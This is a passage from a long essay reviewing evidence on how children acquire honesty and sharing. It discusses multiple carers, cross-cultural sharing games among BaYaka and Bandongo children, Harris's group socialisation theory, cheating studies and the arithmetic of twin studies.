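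None of these counts measures honesty or fairness. A theory from the anthropologist Barry Hewlett comes closer to linking care with values. According to Science News' *Raising Trust*, he and his colleagues think infants learn from their carers whether to trust people, and that intensive care helps Aka children become adults who see their companions as trustworthy and generous. But one or two people could provide intensive care, so the theory doesn't depend on having many carers. Aka adults may also trust their companions because those companions share with them.

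### Many adults and little response

In an institution, a child may meet many adults without being able to rely on any of them. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 with 136 children from six Romanian institutions, whose average age was 22 months. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to foster families and which would stay. Otherwise, foster parents might have chosen the healthiest or most sociable children. The researchers also recruited 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

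*Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* reports that children who stayed in institutions often went through several changes of carer. Children randomly assigned to foster families were less irritable at 16 than those who stayed, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*. This suggests that meeting many adults is not enough to give children an advantage.

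*Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* concerns the same children at about 12. It links early deprivation to poorer associative learning, which is learning that one thing goes with another, and links this poorer learning to depression and social problems. This would matter a good deal for the reward claim, because a child who has trouble connecting what she does with what follows might learn little even from a responsive teacher she meets at seven. But children were randomly assigned to where they lived, not to how well they learned, so the trial is better evidence that foster care helped than that it helped by improving learning.

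The researchers didn't interfere if children in the institutional group later left, and many did, which probably makes foster care look less effective than it was. By about age 12, children in the project had spent between 4 and 100 per cent of their lives in institutions. The evidence review *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment* assessed six reports from the project and found some concerns about risk of bias in each.

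The larger problem is that children who moved to foster care got not only fewer carers but also a home, more attention and adults who were more likely to stay. The trial shows that a series of adults can't replace good care, but not whether reliable responses explain the results. Irritability and depression are also not measures of values.

A defender of the breadth claim can accept all this, because a nurse who comes and goes without responding to a child is hardly a social partner. The child in the institution may have had many adults around her but very few partners. This reply is fair, but it means that the number of carers can't support the claim either, unless someone has also checked that they respond to the child.

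Leaving children where they are and changing how the staff treat them would be more informative. *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children* reviews 17 studies of this kind, most of which taught responsive care. Children's development improved, but the programmes varied too much to tell which parts mattered. A project in St Petersburg combined staff training with structural changes, and *Improving care quality and preventing maltreatment in institutional care* cites benefits up to six years later. If the structural changes also gave each child more consistent carers, we can't attribute all the benefits to responsive care. In Kazakhstan, babies grew better after institutions changed how staff behaved on the wards, but *Case report: Improving quality of care in Kazakhstan institutions* describes only a few infants who had the full programme from early on, and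 it lacks proper controls.

A child can have many carers and still have reliable ones. *Attachment Goes to Court*, which is about custody disputes, argues that a child can be securely attached to several people at once if she has enough time with each and they respond when she needs them. Researchers don't yet know how much time is enough. The Mbendjele children had both many carers and quick responses, so we can't tell from observing them which matters more.

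### When children share as adults do

Sharing is closer to a value than attachment is, and researchers have measured it in many societies. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes a study of three- and five-year-olds from seven cultural groups who divided a few pieces of food between themselves and an experimenter. In four of the groups, children most often kept everything. When the items were more valuable, children in all but one group were overwhelmingly selfish at both ages.

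Differences between societies grow later in childhood. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) studied eight societies in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. What people in a society judged to be right predicted how its adults behaved. In all eight, children became more responsive to new norms in much the same way. As this happened, in middle childhood, their own behaviour began to differ between societies. Supplementary material from *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) describes a similar pattern among 603 children in six societies, who began to punish selfishness in others during middle childhood.

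If having more carers made children learn norms sooner, we might expect the age at which they learn them to vary more. House and colleagues think children develop a universal psychology for responding to norms and then learn the local norm. A reward theorist could reply that children everywhere begin to spend more time outside the family at about this age, so they gain social partners just when their sharing changes. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare children of the same age, in the same society, who began spending more time outside the family earlier or later.

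Children well past the age of four may still know a norm without wanting to follow it. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which German children aged six to nine shared more often when an adult told them they could share as they thought they ought to than when told they could share as they wished. A child who had fully internalised the norm would presumably have shared as often either way.

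Lew-Levy and colleagues' own study compares two peoples who live in the same villages in the Republic of Congo, which removes some of the usual differences between societies. The BaYaka are foragers, and any of them may ask for a share of what another person has. The Bandongo, who fish and farm, have obligations to particular relatives and usually barter or sell outside the family. The two peoples also share with each other, often through long-standing ties between families.

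Adults and children aged five and over played a game with two sweets. They could keep both or give one to an anonymous person, who was BaYaka in one round and Bandongo in the other. The researchers estimated when children's choices came to match those of adults in their own group. They counted a match once children had made 95 per cent of the change from an estimated starting rate of 42 per cent to the adult rate.

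| Who shared with whom | Adults' sharing rate | Estimated age of matching adults | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaYaka with BaYaka | 40% | 11.5 | 5.1 to 18.3 |
| BaYaka with Bandongo | 40% | 12.5 | 6.0 to 19.2 |
| Bandongo with Bandongo | 45% | 13.3 | 6.2 to 20.2 |
| Bandongo with BaYaka | 36% | 12.2 | 6.1 to 18.4 |

Lew-Levy and colleagues expected children to match adults sooner when sharing within their own group. They found no support for this and concluded that children acquire both norms by middle childhood. The estimated ages are too uncertain to be strong evidence. Adults shared about as often as the estimated starting rate, so there was little change from which to estimate an age. The model also assumed in advance that the midpoint of any change would fall at around age ten, which may have shaped the result.

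BaYaka adults, who live by a norm of sharing with everyone, gave sweets away in the game no more often than Bandongo adults. The game may be too unlike daily life to bring out either group's norm. If the game measures a general willingness to share, growing up where people constantly share didn't increase that willingness. The recipient was anonymous, but choices weren't private, because a research assistant from the participant's own group ran the game and a camera recorded it.

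Researchers interviewed 66 adults about how they had learned to share. For sharing within their own group, BaYaka adults named an average of 2.7 people they had learned from, and Bandongo adults named 3.1. Both groups named mothers most often, and peers were among the five most common answers. Most Bandongo said someone had instructed them, while most BaYaka said they had watched others. One Bandongo woman remembered her father catching her after she had cooked a meal and eaten all of it. He told her to give others at least a little, and she worked out that if she never shared, nobody would share with her.

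Her father's advice and her prediction about other people are hard to separate, even in a single memory. Adults may also forget less obvious ways of learning. Lew-Levy and colleagues had seen BaYaka children carrying plates of food to other households, but no BaYaka adult mentioned being given such a task.

The researchers suggest that BaYaka children may form a general rule about sharing because they can see it in so many households. Bandongo homes are further apart and more private. This explanation resembles the breadth claim, except that the children learn by watching and need no reward. Alternatively, Bandongo parents may have more to explain, because a rule that depends on rank, kinship and past favours is harder to pick up by watching than a rule to share with everyone.

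Reward may also be less direct among the BaYaka than the proposal assumes. Adults seldom punish a particular person for failing to share. Instead, they blame a bad hunt on improper sharing, condemn selfishness in public speeches or satirise selfish behaviour by acting it out. But carers among the neighbouring Aka may insult, hit or withhold food from a child who refuses to share. Two forager peoples with many carers can therefore teach sharing in quite different ways.

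Records of children's actual sharing suggest that it depends on particular relationships. Crittenden and Zes (2015), in *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, found that these children in Tanzania shared more often, and in larger amounts, as they got older. Most pairs who shared did so in both directions, whether or not they were related. Ben, with his separate records, would behave in roughly this way. A child who shares with everyone who shares with her may look generous without having a general value, and we could tell only by seeing how she treats someone who can't repay her.

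### Norms that children make

Children have to get along with other children as well as adults. Lew-Levy and Amir argue in *Children as agents of cultural adaptation* that children absorb adult culture but also have peer cultures, which are lasting sets of activities, values and concerns that they create and pass on among themselves. Examples include games, rhymes, cures for minor ailments, and rules for sharing and bartering food. Children often change what they borrow from adults, for example by using adults' ways of settling conflicts to sort out a quarrel in a game.

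BaYaka children at play may divide food into tiny portions and send them to one another, much as adults do with a meal. Israeli children have their own ritual for sharing sweets. In an experiment that Lew-Levy and colleagues cite, five-year-olds made up norms for a new cooperative game without an adult telling them to.

The proposal usually treats other people as a fixed audience whose responses a child has to learn. But if children make norms together, each child is also part of the others' audience, as the agents were in the berry-planting simulation. Children on a playground can then develop a rule that adults don't want. Suppose the girl's teacher thanks her for reporting who broke a window, but her friends refuse to play with her because she told tales. Honesty now works with only some of her partners. She may keep owning up to her own mistakes while staying quiet about her friends'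 mistakes. She could learn this distinction more easily from her friends than from her teacher.

Time spent with other children also makes it harder to say which childhoods have few social partners. In some Maya, Tsimane and Ni-Vanuatu communities, young children hear most of their language from other children. Many carers of Mbendjele children are not yet adults. A European child with only two carers at home may spend her day with 25 classmates. She has fewer carers than a BaYaka child but may well have as many social partners, though most of hers will be about her own age.

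Lew-Levy and Amir make a good case that children create and pass on norms, but this doesn't show that those norms last into adulthood. A child could stop following a rule for dividing sweets after leaving school. Lew-Levy and Amir also note that children in several societies name their parents as their main teachers, while observers see children teach each other a great deal. Children may not notice how much they learn from each other, or parents may teach the things that children consider important.

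### Isolating the number of carers

Societies with many carers also differ from others in ways besides childcare that could produce generosity. *Development of social learning and play in BaYaka hunter-gatherers of Congo* reports that the BaYaka rely heavily on cooperation, food sharing and shared childcare, and have rules for cutting up and distributing meat. A BaYaka child could learn to share by delivering food, hearing speeches about selfishness or watching a hunter divide an animal, regardless of how many people cared for her as a baby. Generosity could also lead to shared childcare, because people who already value helping one another are more likely to look after each other's children.

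Kinship also complicates these comparisons, because carers who are related to a child may share some of her genes and may have grown up with the same rules as one another. Researchers comparing societies could then mistake the effect of carers' agreement for the effect of how many carers a child has.

Comparing children within one village would remove many of these differences. Researchers could record how many people respond to each child, how reliably they respond and how much their responses agree, then see how the child treats a stranger a few years later. Families with more helpers may still be richer or better liked, so randomly assigning children to few or many carers would be more reliable. Nurseries could do this without giving any child poor care, by varying how they divide work among equally well-trained staff.

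Two groups would not be enough. If a nursery divides the same hours of care among more people, a child spends less time with each of them and may become less attached to them. Three arrangements would help to separate these effects:

| Arrangement | Hours with each carer per week | Total hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Two carers | 10 | 20 |
| Four carers, same total | 5 | 20 |
| Four carers, same time with each | 10 | 40 |

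All the carers would need to stay for the whole study and respond equally reliably. Afterwards, an unfamiliar adult could give each child a chance to own up to an accident or share something she wanted to keep, both in private and in company. If the number of carers matters in itself, both groups with four should do better than the group with two. If children do better only with four carers for ten hours each, the extra hours of care may be the reason. If the group with four carers for five hours each does worst, children probably need enough time with each carer before more carers can help.

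## Evidence on consistency across settings and into adulthood

If a nursery ran that experiment and the children with four carers owned up to an unfamiliar adult more often than the children with two, we still wouldn't know whether they also owned up at a football club or at their cousins' house, or whether they would do so at thirty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* treats these as separate questions. A temperate person should be temperate repeatedly in the same kind of situation, such as eating at restaurants (stability), and also when she eats at home, at an airport or alone (consistency). The breadth claim predicts consistency, while the persistence claim predicts stability and that the behaviour will survive without reward.

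### Cheating in different settings

In a study published in 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave children many chances to cheat in different settings. The correlations between settings were low, so a child who cheated in one might well be honest in another. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that children acquire honesty as a general value.

Later reanalyses found more consistency when they combined several measures. The reason is partly arithmetical. Whether a child cheats on one occasion depends on many things besides honesty, such as whether she already knew the answers or sat close to the teacher, and these accidents tend to cancel out over many occasions. If any two tests correlate at r, the average of k tests correlates with the average of k others at:

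kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When single tests correlate at 0.2, one hardly predicts another, but the averages of two sets of ten tests correlate at about 0.71, and the averages of two sets of thirty at about 0.88.

But an average can be steady even when a child behaves differently in different settings. A boy who cheats on every test at school and never at home would get the same score every time if each average covered five school tests and five home tests. Such averages show that some children cheat more than others overall, which is not enough to support the breadth claim.

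A better check would average ten tests at home, average ten at school, and correlate the two averages. If the low correlations came only from accidents, this correlation should also be about 0.71. But suppose children learn separately how to behave in each place, so that tests within a setting correlate at 0.2 but a home test and a school test correlate at only 0.05. The two averages would then correlate at about 0.18, even with careful measurement.

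Even that result would not refute the proposal, which predicts consistent honesty only in children whose partners respond to honesty similarly. A correlation for a whole school combines these children with others whose parents welcome confessions but whose friends despise them. A defender of the proposal should therefore be able to say in advance which children will be consistent.

Adults are fairly predictable, at least in similar situations. The University of Marburg's *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations* (2024) reports that Isabel Thielmann and her colleagues measured dishonesty in 1,916 people on three occasions up to three years apart. The tasks included a coin toss, a lottery and a "mind game". Lying brought people money or spared them tedious work, and it could not incriminate them.

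In a typical coin-toss task, people toss a coin in private and earn a bonus if they report heads. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but if 75 out of 100 report heads, about 25 of them probably saw tails. Repeating the task can show whether the same people keep lying. If half of the participants lie whenever they see tails and the other half never lie, 75 per cent will report heads in each round, and about 56 per cent will report heads in all of three rounds. If everyone instead lies about half of the tails they see, 75 per cent will still report heads in each round, but only about 42 per cent will do so in all three.

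These figures are invented, and Thielmann's team developed a more elaborate statistical model, but the logic is similar. The team found strong consistency in dishonest behaviour in most cases, even though they varied the task, the kind of reward and its size. According to the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?*, earlier research had found little consistency.

This is useful evidence for the persistence claim because people could gain by lying and nobody could catch them. A person who stays honest under those conditions, year after year, behaves as we would expect if she had internalised honesty. But the study doesn't show how she became honest. Genes could make some people consistently more honest than others, and so could a firm decision at twenty. The tasks are also a weak test of breadth, since someone who tells a researcher the truth about a coin may still lie to her husband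 about money.

Adolescents look less predictable than adults. In *Who Cheats?*, Keller and Kiss (2024) examine whether adolescents' background characteristics explain their dishonesty, and conclude that it is much more spontaneous than researchers had thought and that the situation probably shapes it. This doesn't directly contradict the adult findings, because a teenager could cheat at every opportunity for reasons unrelated to her background. But if families taught honesty in a lasting way, we might expect background to predict dishonesty better than it does.

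### Separate lessons for home and school

In *Where Is the Child's Environment?*, Judith Rich Harris (1995) proposed that children learn separately how to behave in each social setting. She thought psychologists had made a basic mistake about how learning spreads. In her view, what children learn at home helps them there, but they learn how to behave outside the home in their peer groups, where they also take on the culture they keep. She called this group socialisation theory.

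Either half of the theory could be right even if the other is wrong. In *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments*, Harris (2000) admitted that future research might not support her view of peers, but she thought there was already ample evidence that children learn separately in each setting. She said the science had been held back by the opposite belief, that children find it easier to reuse an old lesson than to learn one that fits their current situation. A child who learns as Harris describes is like one who keeps a separate record for each partner, but with a record for each setting instead.

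She predicted that teaching parents to handle their children better would improve the children's behaviour at home but not at school, while a programme at school would improve behaviour at school. Most published trials couldn't test this because some had no control group, some measured behaviour only at home, and some trained teachers as well as parents.

Harris found one trial that met all her conditions, a 1999 study by Forgatch and DeGarmo of a programme that took place only in the home. Teachers who didn't know which families had taken part rated the children at school, and their ratings showed no difference between the two groups. Forgatch and DeGarmo had expected a difference, and they emphasised a further analysis in which the children of parents who had improved most also tended to improve at school.

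Harris objected that this gave up the advantage of an experiment. Random assignment makes the two groups genetically similar on average, but parents who respond well to a programme may differ genetically from parents who don't, and so may their children. Her logic was right, but one trial with no detectable difference is still only modest evidence, since a small effect at school could have escaped notice. Wierson and Forehand summarised many years of work on training parents in 1994 and reported much the same pattern. Parents saw improvement at home, but researchers had been unable to show any at school.

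These results are less of a problem for the theory that children learn from many partners than for theories that give parents most of the influence. If the sorting claim is right, behaviour that only parents reward should remain a habit the child shows only with parents. Harris would expect a programme that trains parents and teachers together to improve the child's behaviour at home and at school, because the child has learned a separate lesson in each place, whereas the breadth claim implies that some of the improvement should also appear in a third place, such as a swimming club whose coach knows nothing about the programme.

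Webster-Stratton's 1998 programme came close to providing such a test. It trained both parents and teachers in Head Start, an American preschool scheme for poor families. But the trained teachers also rated the children's behaviour in class. A rating from someone outside both settings would have been much more informative. A comparison group in which only parents were trained, but received twice as much training, would also help, since otherwise any spread could come from the extra training.

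Harris's theory also changes how we interpret Grazyna Kochanska's observations of young children. Kochanska distinguished children who follow a mother's rule willingly, and often keep to it when she is out of the room, from those who follow it only under supervision. When the willing children obey in private, that is evidence that they have internalised the rule. But the mother had set the rule herself, so a boy who leaves the forbidden toys alone may have learned only how to behave when his mother has told him what to do. We can't assume that he would leave another child's toys alone at school.

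To combine the two approaches, a researcher would have to leave the same children alone with a temptation at home, at school and somewhere new, then repeat the test some years later. Willing obedience at home should predict behaviour in the new place if the children have acquired a value. If Harris is right, it should predict little beyond behaviour at home, after allowing for genetic influences.

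### Replies to Harris

*Parents, Peer Groups, and Other Socializing Influences* (Vandell, 2000) reviewed the evidence for three of Harris's propositions: that parents have no long-term effects on children's psychological characteristics, that peer groups are the main environmental influence, and that what a child learns in a relationship with one person doesn't generalise. Vandell thought Harris had attacked a straw man, since hardly any developmental psychologist believed that parenting had the same effect on every child. Harris replied that she had never said they believed this.

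Their disagreement was narrower than the publicity suggested. Both accepted that babies differ from birth, that children influence their parents and that people outside the family matter. But Vandell held that family influences are generally the most important. On this view, early experience with parents affects how a child later gets on with peers, and good parenting can keep a teenager away from the wrong crowd.

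The family could also matter in that way without any habit spreading directly from home to school. A mother who chooses the neighbourhood, or makes her house welcoming to her daughter's friends, has some influence over who else will respond to her daughter. The daughter would then learn from these many partners. Trials that follow children for a few months could easily miss this influence.

The psychologist Jerome Kagan offered more direct evidence from a study of babies who reacted strongly to new things at four months, and so were more likely to become timid. Those whose mothers were relatively tough with them were less likely to be timid at 21 months. Harris replied that a test at four months can't rule out genetic influences that appear later. The same genes can give a person blond hair at five and brown hair at twenty-five, for example. A tough mother may also pass on genes for boldness.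 The objection is reasonable, but it shows only that the mothers' behaviour might not be the cause.

Harris also criticised studies that ask teenagers both how their parents treat them and how they themselves behave. In 1996, Pike and colleagues asked parents and teenagers the same questions about the parent's negative behaviour and the teenager's antisocial behaviour. Each person's two answers were correlated, but the parents' answers to one question barely correlated with the teenagers' answers to the other. Some of the link between harsh parenting and bad behaviour may therefore exist only in respondents' perceptions. The same problem affects any study that asks people to recall how much approval they received and then to rate their own values.

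Harris's own theory needs as much scrutiny as her criticisms. She argues that children are socialised by identifying with a peer group and adopting its norms. She thinks the personality differences that genes don't explain arise because children find different places within the group. In 2000 she admitted that this second idea was largely untested. She later told Scientific American that the theory had been incomplete, although she still thought it explained socialisation well.

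According to a review of her 1998 book, *The Nurture Assumption*, Harris also conceded that religion and ways of preparing food may be exceptions because they may be private matters. Friends seldom see how a family prays or cooks, so they have little opportunity to change it. Some moral habits may be private in the same way. A teenager's friends know whether she reports them to a teacher, but probably not whether she is honest with her father.

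### How twin studies divide up the differences

Much of Harris's case against parental influence rests on studies of twins and adopted children. The usual method, which Byrnes explains in *Heritability*, divides the differences between people in a population into three parts. A is the effects of genes that add together. C is the shared environment, meaning whatever makes children in the same family more alike apart from their genes. E is everything else, including measurement error.

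Here is an invented example. Researchers ask many pairs of adult twins how much honesty matters to them. The answers correlate at 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Both kinds of twins grew up together, so both share C. Identical twins also share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. This gives two equations:

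A + C = 0.45

½A + C = 0.25

Subtracting the second from the first gives ½A = 0.20, so A is 0.40, C is 0.05 and E is the remaining 0.55. The researchers would attribute 40 per cent of the variation to genes, 5 per cent to the shared environment and 55 per cent to everything else.

Harris attributed 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in adult personality to genes and 0 to 10 per cent to the shared environment, which left 40 to 50 per cent. Measurement error may account for about 20 percentage points of that remainder. On average, adopted children who grow up in the same home are no more alike in personality as adults than strangers are.

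Personality differs from values, however, since a cheerful person and a gloomy one can care equally about honesty. The Israeli twin study that Grusec reported did measure values, but in seven-year-olds, who are too young to show what lasts. The near-zero estimates for the shared environment come from adults. Criminal behaviour is closer to honesty than cheerfulness is, and one estimate attributes 26 per cent of the variation in criminal behaviour from childhood to early adulthood to the shared environment. Some of those years fall before the children left home, so this figure is also weak evidence about whether the influence lasts.

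Byrnes discusses several assumptions that can distort the estimates. One is that being treated as identical doesn't itself make identical twins more alike. Some parents have been wrong about which kind of twins they had, and comparisons of these families suggest the assumption is reasonable. Parents are also often genetically similar to each other, which makes fraternal twins more alike than the method assumes and inflates C.

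A third assumption, that the effects of genes simply add together, can hide the family's influence. Genes may also act in combination, so that two of them together have an effect that neither has alone. Fraternal twins share about half of their varying genes but only about a quarter of the pairs. Suppose the true contributions are 20 per cent from genes that add together, 20 per cent from genes acting in pairs, 10 per cent from the shared environment and 50 per cent from everything else. Identical twins would then correlate at 0.50, and fraternal twins at 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10, or 0.25. The two equations above would give A = 0.50 and C = 0, missing the 10 per cent that came from the family.

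Byrnes thinks such combinations matter a great deal for personality. But adoption studies don't have this problem, and they also usually find that the shared environment has a small effect. The families in these studies mostly live in developed countries and are seldom extremely poor, so the conclusion doesn't extend to a child in a Romanian institution.

### What a small family share can hide

Twin studies explain differences between people, so they are poor at detecting lessons that everybody learns. Everyone learns a language from other people, and Byrnes points out that genes explain none of the variation in native language across the world. But in a town where every family speaks Portuguese, a child's family won't explain any differences in native language either, because there are none.

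If most families, schools and playgrounds welcome honesty, as the proposal supposes, then which home a child grows up in should make little difference, and we would expect a small C. An inborn concern for honesty would also produce a small C, so the finding is consistent with both accounts. It does count against a theory in which each family instills its own values in its children.

Harris made a related distinction in 2000. She defined socialisation as the process that makes children behave more like one another, and personality as the ways in which they continue to differ. Twin studies of personality therefore provide more evidence about personality than about socialisation.

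Where people do differ, some of the variation attributed to E may still come from social learning. Suppose genes account for half of the variation in some value, and learning from ten social partners accounts for the other half. Two twins share two of these partners, their parents, but each has eight friends, teachers and relatives whom the other hardly knows. If all the partners matter equally and their influences are unrelated, the learned halves of the twins' values will correlate at 2/10, or 0.2. C is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, and E is 40 per cent. Other people taught these twins everything they didn't inherit, so a small C doesn't show that upbringing hardly counts.

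Parents may also treat each of their children differently. They tend to report treating them alike, with correlations between siblings of about 0.7, but the correlation is about 0.25 when children describe how their parents treat them and about 0.2 when researchers observe the families. Anything a parent does differently for each child counts toward E, not C.

A sensible objection to relying on this is that siblings' upbringings should be alike to some degree, because a patient parent is probably more patient than average with all her children, and a drunk and neglectful one is probably worse than average with all of them. If upbringing had a large effect in a consistent direction, some of that effect should appear in C. Parents can also treat siblings differently because the children themselves differ. For example, a mother who applies the same rule to all her children will punish a defiant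 son much more often than his obedient sister.

Harris used birth order to separate the parent's influence from the child's. Firstborn and second-born children don't differ genetically in any systematic way, but their parents treat them differently. In one body of research, about two thirds of the American and British mothers admitted that they loved one child more. Of these, at least 80 per cent in each country felt more affection for the younger child. If a mother's affection had a strong and lasting effect on personality, younger siblings should turn out differently from older ones. Ernst and Angst, who studied 7,582 young adults and surveyed research from around the world, found no consistent effect of birth order.

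The same researchers also found no consistent effect of being an only child, which is the most direct evidence in the debate about twins on whether the number of partners matters. A brother or sister is one more person at home whose responses a child has to learn. If an extra partner made much difference, only children should differ noticeably from other children. But they may spend more time with adults or friends, which could make up for the missing partner. The research also measured personality, so it doesn't show whether only children are more or less honest with strangers.

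Another finding is harder to reconcile with the ten-partner example. Researchers have tried to identify what makes up E by measuring siblings' different experiences, including how parents, teachers and friends treated each of them. Byrnes reports that none of these had an effect distinguishable from zero. Eric Turkheimer, the behaviour geneticist who drew attention to this, called it the "gloomy prospect". The rest of E may be mostly luck, measurement error and biological accidents. For instance, identical twins differ by about 360 new mutations, and one twin may happen to meet a friend who helps him find a job and a wife.

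A defender can answer that these studies measured how well siblings got on with their friends and teachers, rather than how many people thanked each of them for owning up. Many small influences could also add up to a large one, even if each is too small to detect. Both replies could be right, but neither turns this evidence into positive support for the proposal. A twin study could provide such support by recording how various people respond to each twin's honesty, then comparing the twins in adulthood. Identical twins would be best, because genes could explain very little of any difference between them.

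### Adults in changed surroundings

In the same interview, Harris described a change in parenting across a whole society as a kind of experiment. Parents now hit their children less than they used to and give them more praise and physical affection. She claimed that adults are nevertheless as aggressive as their grandparents were, and no happier or more self-confident.

Harris's comparison is weak evidence against the view that more praise produces better adults, because many things besides parenting changed over those decades and there was no control group. What children were praised for may also matter more than how much praise they received. If parents praise a drawing, a tidy bedroom and a half-hearted apology with equal warmth, a child can't learn from the praise which behaviour people value. We can therefore infer little from the comparison about children whose social partners respond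 selectively to honesty.

Harris and Byrnes agree that parents have little lasting influence, but they disagree about how much adults change. Harris thought that socialisation leaves habits that adults can't easily change. Byrnes argues that people go on learning, so a woman who moves among new people should come to behave as they do. What she says in public would be a poor test of whether her values have changed. She may praise honesty at work because her colleagues do, or keep quiet about a lie that would have shocked her at twenty, and still care about the same things as before.

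Private cheating tasks would be a better test. Researchers could ask a large group of people to report coin tosses before they took jobs in either scrupulous or dishonest firms, and again a few years later. Each time, they would toss once alone and once in front of colleagues, with only the participant able to see the coin. If people in the dishonest firms later claimed more heads than before, but only in front of colleagues, their new partners would have changed what they were willing to show. If they also claimed more when alone, the honesty they learned as children would have been less durable than the persistence claim requires. Since people may choose firms that suit them, the researchers would need to find workers whom an employer had assigned to branches by chance.
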